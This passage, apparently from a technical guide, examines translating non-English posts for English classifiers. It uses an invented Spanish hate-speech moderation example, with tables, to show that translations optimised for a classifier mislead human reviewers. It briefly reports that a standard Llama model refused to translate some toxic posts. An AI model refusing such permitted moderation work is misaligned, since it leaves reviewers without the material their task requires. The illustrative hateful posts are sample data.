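The opposing view is that someone usually ends up reading the translations. When the labels look wrong, someone has to find out why, and a list of translated tweets that all read "I'm sorry" doesn't help. A person affected by a label may appeal, and then the translation becomes evidence. The company may replace the classifier, and a translator that has adapted to the old one's peculiarities may not suit the new one. Someone may also want to use the translations for another task. Tebbifakhr and colleagues showed that one translator can serve two tasks, but the developer has to know both in advance and have labels for them.

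An unfaithful translation is also more dangerous than a list of numbers, because it looks like something the author wrote. A reviewer handling an appeal might well quote a mistranslation such as "I hate them" as the author's own words.

Even a reasonable-looking translation may not explain the label. In one Swahili example, the second sentence follows from the first, and the classifier chose the correct label when given the soft translation. But the most probable English words in that translation were "I got some information about going to Washington, D.C." and "I was sent to DC", and the second doesn't follow from the first. Given those words as plain text, the classifier answered "neutral", which fits the English but is wrong for the Swahili. A person checking the label from the soft translation against these English words would have thought it was wrong, although it was correct.

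The first view is right about the label. The best answer to the second is to translate the original again for anyone who needs to read it. This works only if the original is still available and the reader knows that the stored English isn't a real translation, so the developer has to keep the originals and mark the optimised text as internal. If privacy rules or storage limits require deleting the originals, the stored translation has to be faithful from the start.

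### A moderator who sees only the optimised translation

Hate-speech moderation shows what happens otherwise. Suppose a platform translates Spanish posts into English with an optimised translator, an English classifier flags some as hateful, and a reviewer who doesn't know Spanish confirms or reverses each flag. The posts, translations and figures in this example are invented.

| Spanish post | Ordinary translation | Optimised translation | Right decision |
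|---|---|---|---|
| Vuelve a tu país, aquí no queremos a gente como tú. | Go back to your country, we don't want people like you here. | I hate them. | remove |
| Hoy me han gritado «vuelve a tu país» en el autobús. | Today someone shouted "go back to your country" at me on the bus. | I hate them. | keep |
| Mañana a las ocho los esperamos a la salida de la mezquita. | Tomorrow at eight we'll be waiting for them outside the mosque. | I hate them. | remove and alert the police |
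| Qué limpio estaba el barrio antes de que llegaran ellos. | How clean the neighbourhood was before they came. | What a nice day. | remove |

The reviewer sees the same sentence for the first three posts and confirms all three flags. A victim of abuse wrote the second post, and the translation presents the insult she quoted as her own opinion. The classifier labelled the English correctly, so examining the classifier wouldn't reveal the error. If she appeals, the file contains a hateful sentence that she never wrote. The third post gives a time and a place, which the reviewer never sees. The fourth isn't flagged, and if another user reports it, the reviewer will see a remark about the weather and dismiss the report.

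An optimised translator can improve the classifier and still leave many more wrong flags after human review. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts are hateful. With ordinary translations, the classifier flags 75% of the hateful posts and 4% of the others. With optimised ones, it flags 80% and 3%. A reviewer who reads ordinary translations reverses 90% of the wrong flags and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones, which leaves 38 wrong flags and about 356 right ones. A reviewer who reads only "I hate them" for each flagged post reverses none, which leaves 285 wrong flags and 400 right ones.

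| Classifier reads | Reviewer reads | Hateful posts removed | Other posts wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary translation | ordinary translation | 356 | 38 |
| optimised translation | optimised translation | 400 | 285 |
| optimised translation | ordinary translation | 380 | 29 |

The optimised translator improves classification, but wrong removals rise from 38 to 285 when the reviewer sees only its output. Giving the reviewer a separate ordinary translation keeps the classifier's gain and reduces wrong removals to 29. The platform needs this second translation only for posts that are flagged, reported or appealed, here about 700 of the 10,000.

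The second translator also needs testing. In the Meta study, a standard Llama model refused to translate some toxic posts, which would leave the reviewer without a translation. Training the same model further on translation data reduced refusals in every language. People checked a sample of the posts the standard model had refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them.

The platform may later install a new classifier to separate threats from insults. That classifier can't find the post about the mosque among 400 posts all translated as "I hate them". The platform can translate the posts again if it has kept the Spanish originals, but otherwise the information is lost.

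### Which option fits which situation

| Situation | Option to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| No one has yet measured how much translation lowers the classifier's score | ordinary translation | the score on labelled source texts and, if possible, on human translations of them |
| The developer has the classifier's English training data | retraining the classifier on round-trip translations | how much of the loss comes from the mismatch in style |
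| A hundred or more labelled source texts, and a simple task such as sentiment | a multilingual classifier trained on them | whether it beats ordinary translation on new texts |
| A widely used language and few labels | a large language model that labels the source text | English and source-language instructions, cost and consistency |
| A language with little training text | ordinary translation and direct labelling, side by side | errors in the words that decide the label |
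| A new language without labelled texts | ordinary translation | a small labelled test set before using a translator adapted to another language |
| A fixed English classifier that returns probabilities, a few hundred labels, and no human readers | an optimised translator | a second classifier, each class's F1, and whether the originals remain available |
| The same, but people review errors or hear appeals | an optimised translator for the classifier and an ordinary one for the people | that reviewers never receive the optimised text as a translation |
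| The originals can't be kept, or other programs will use the translations | ordinary translation, or a reward that includes meaning | adequacy, and the score on a second task |
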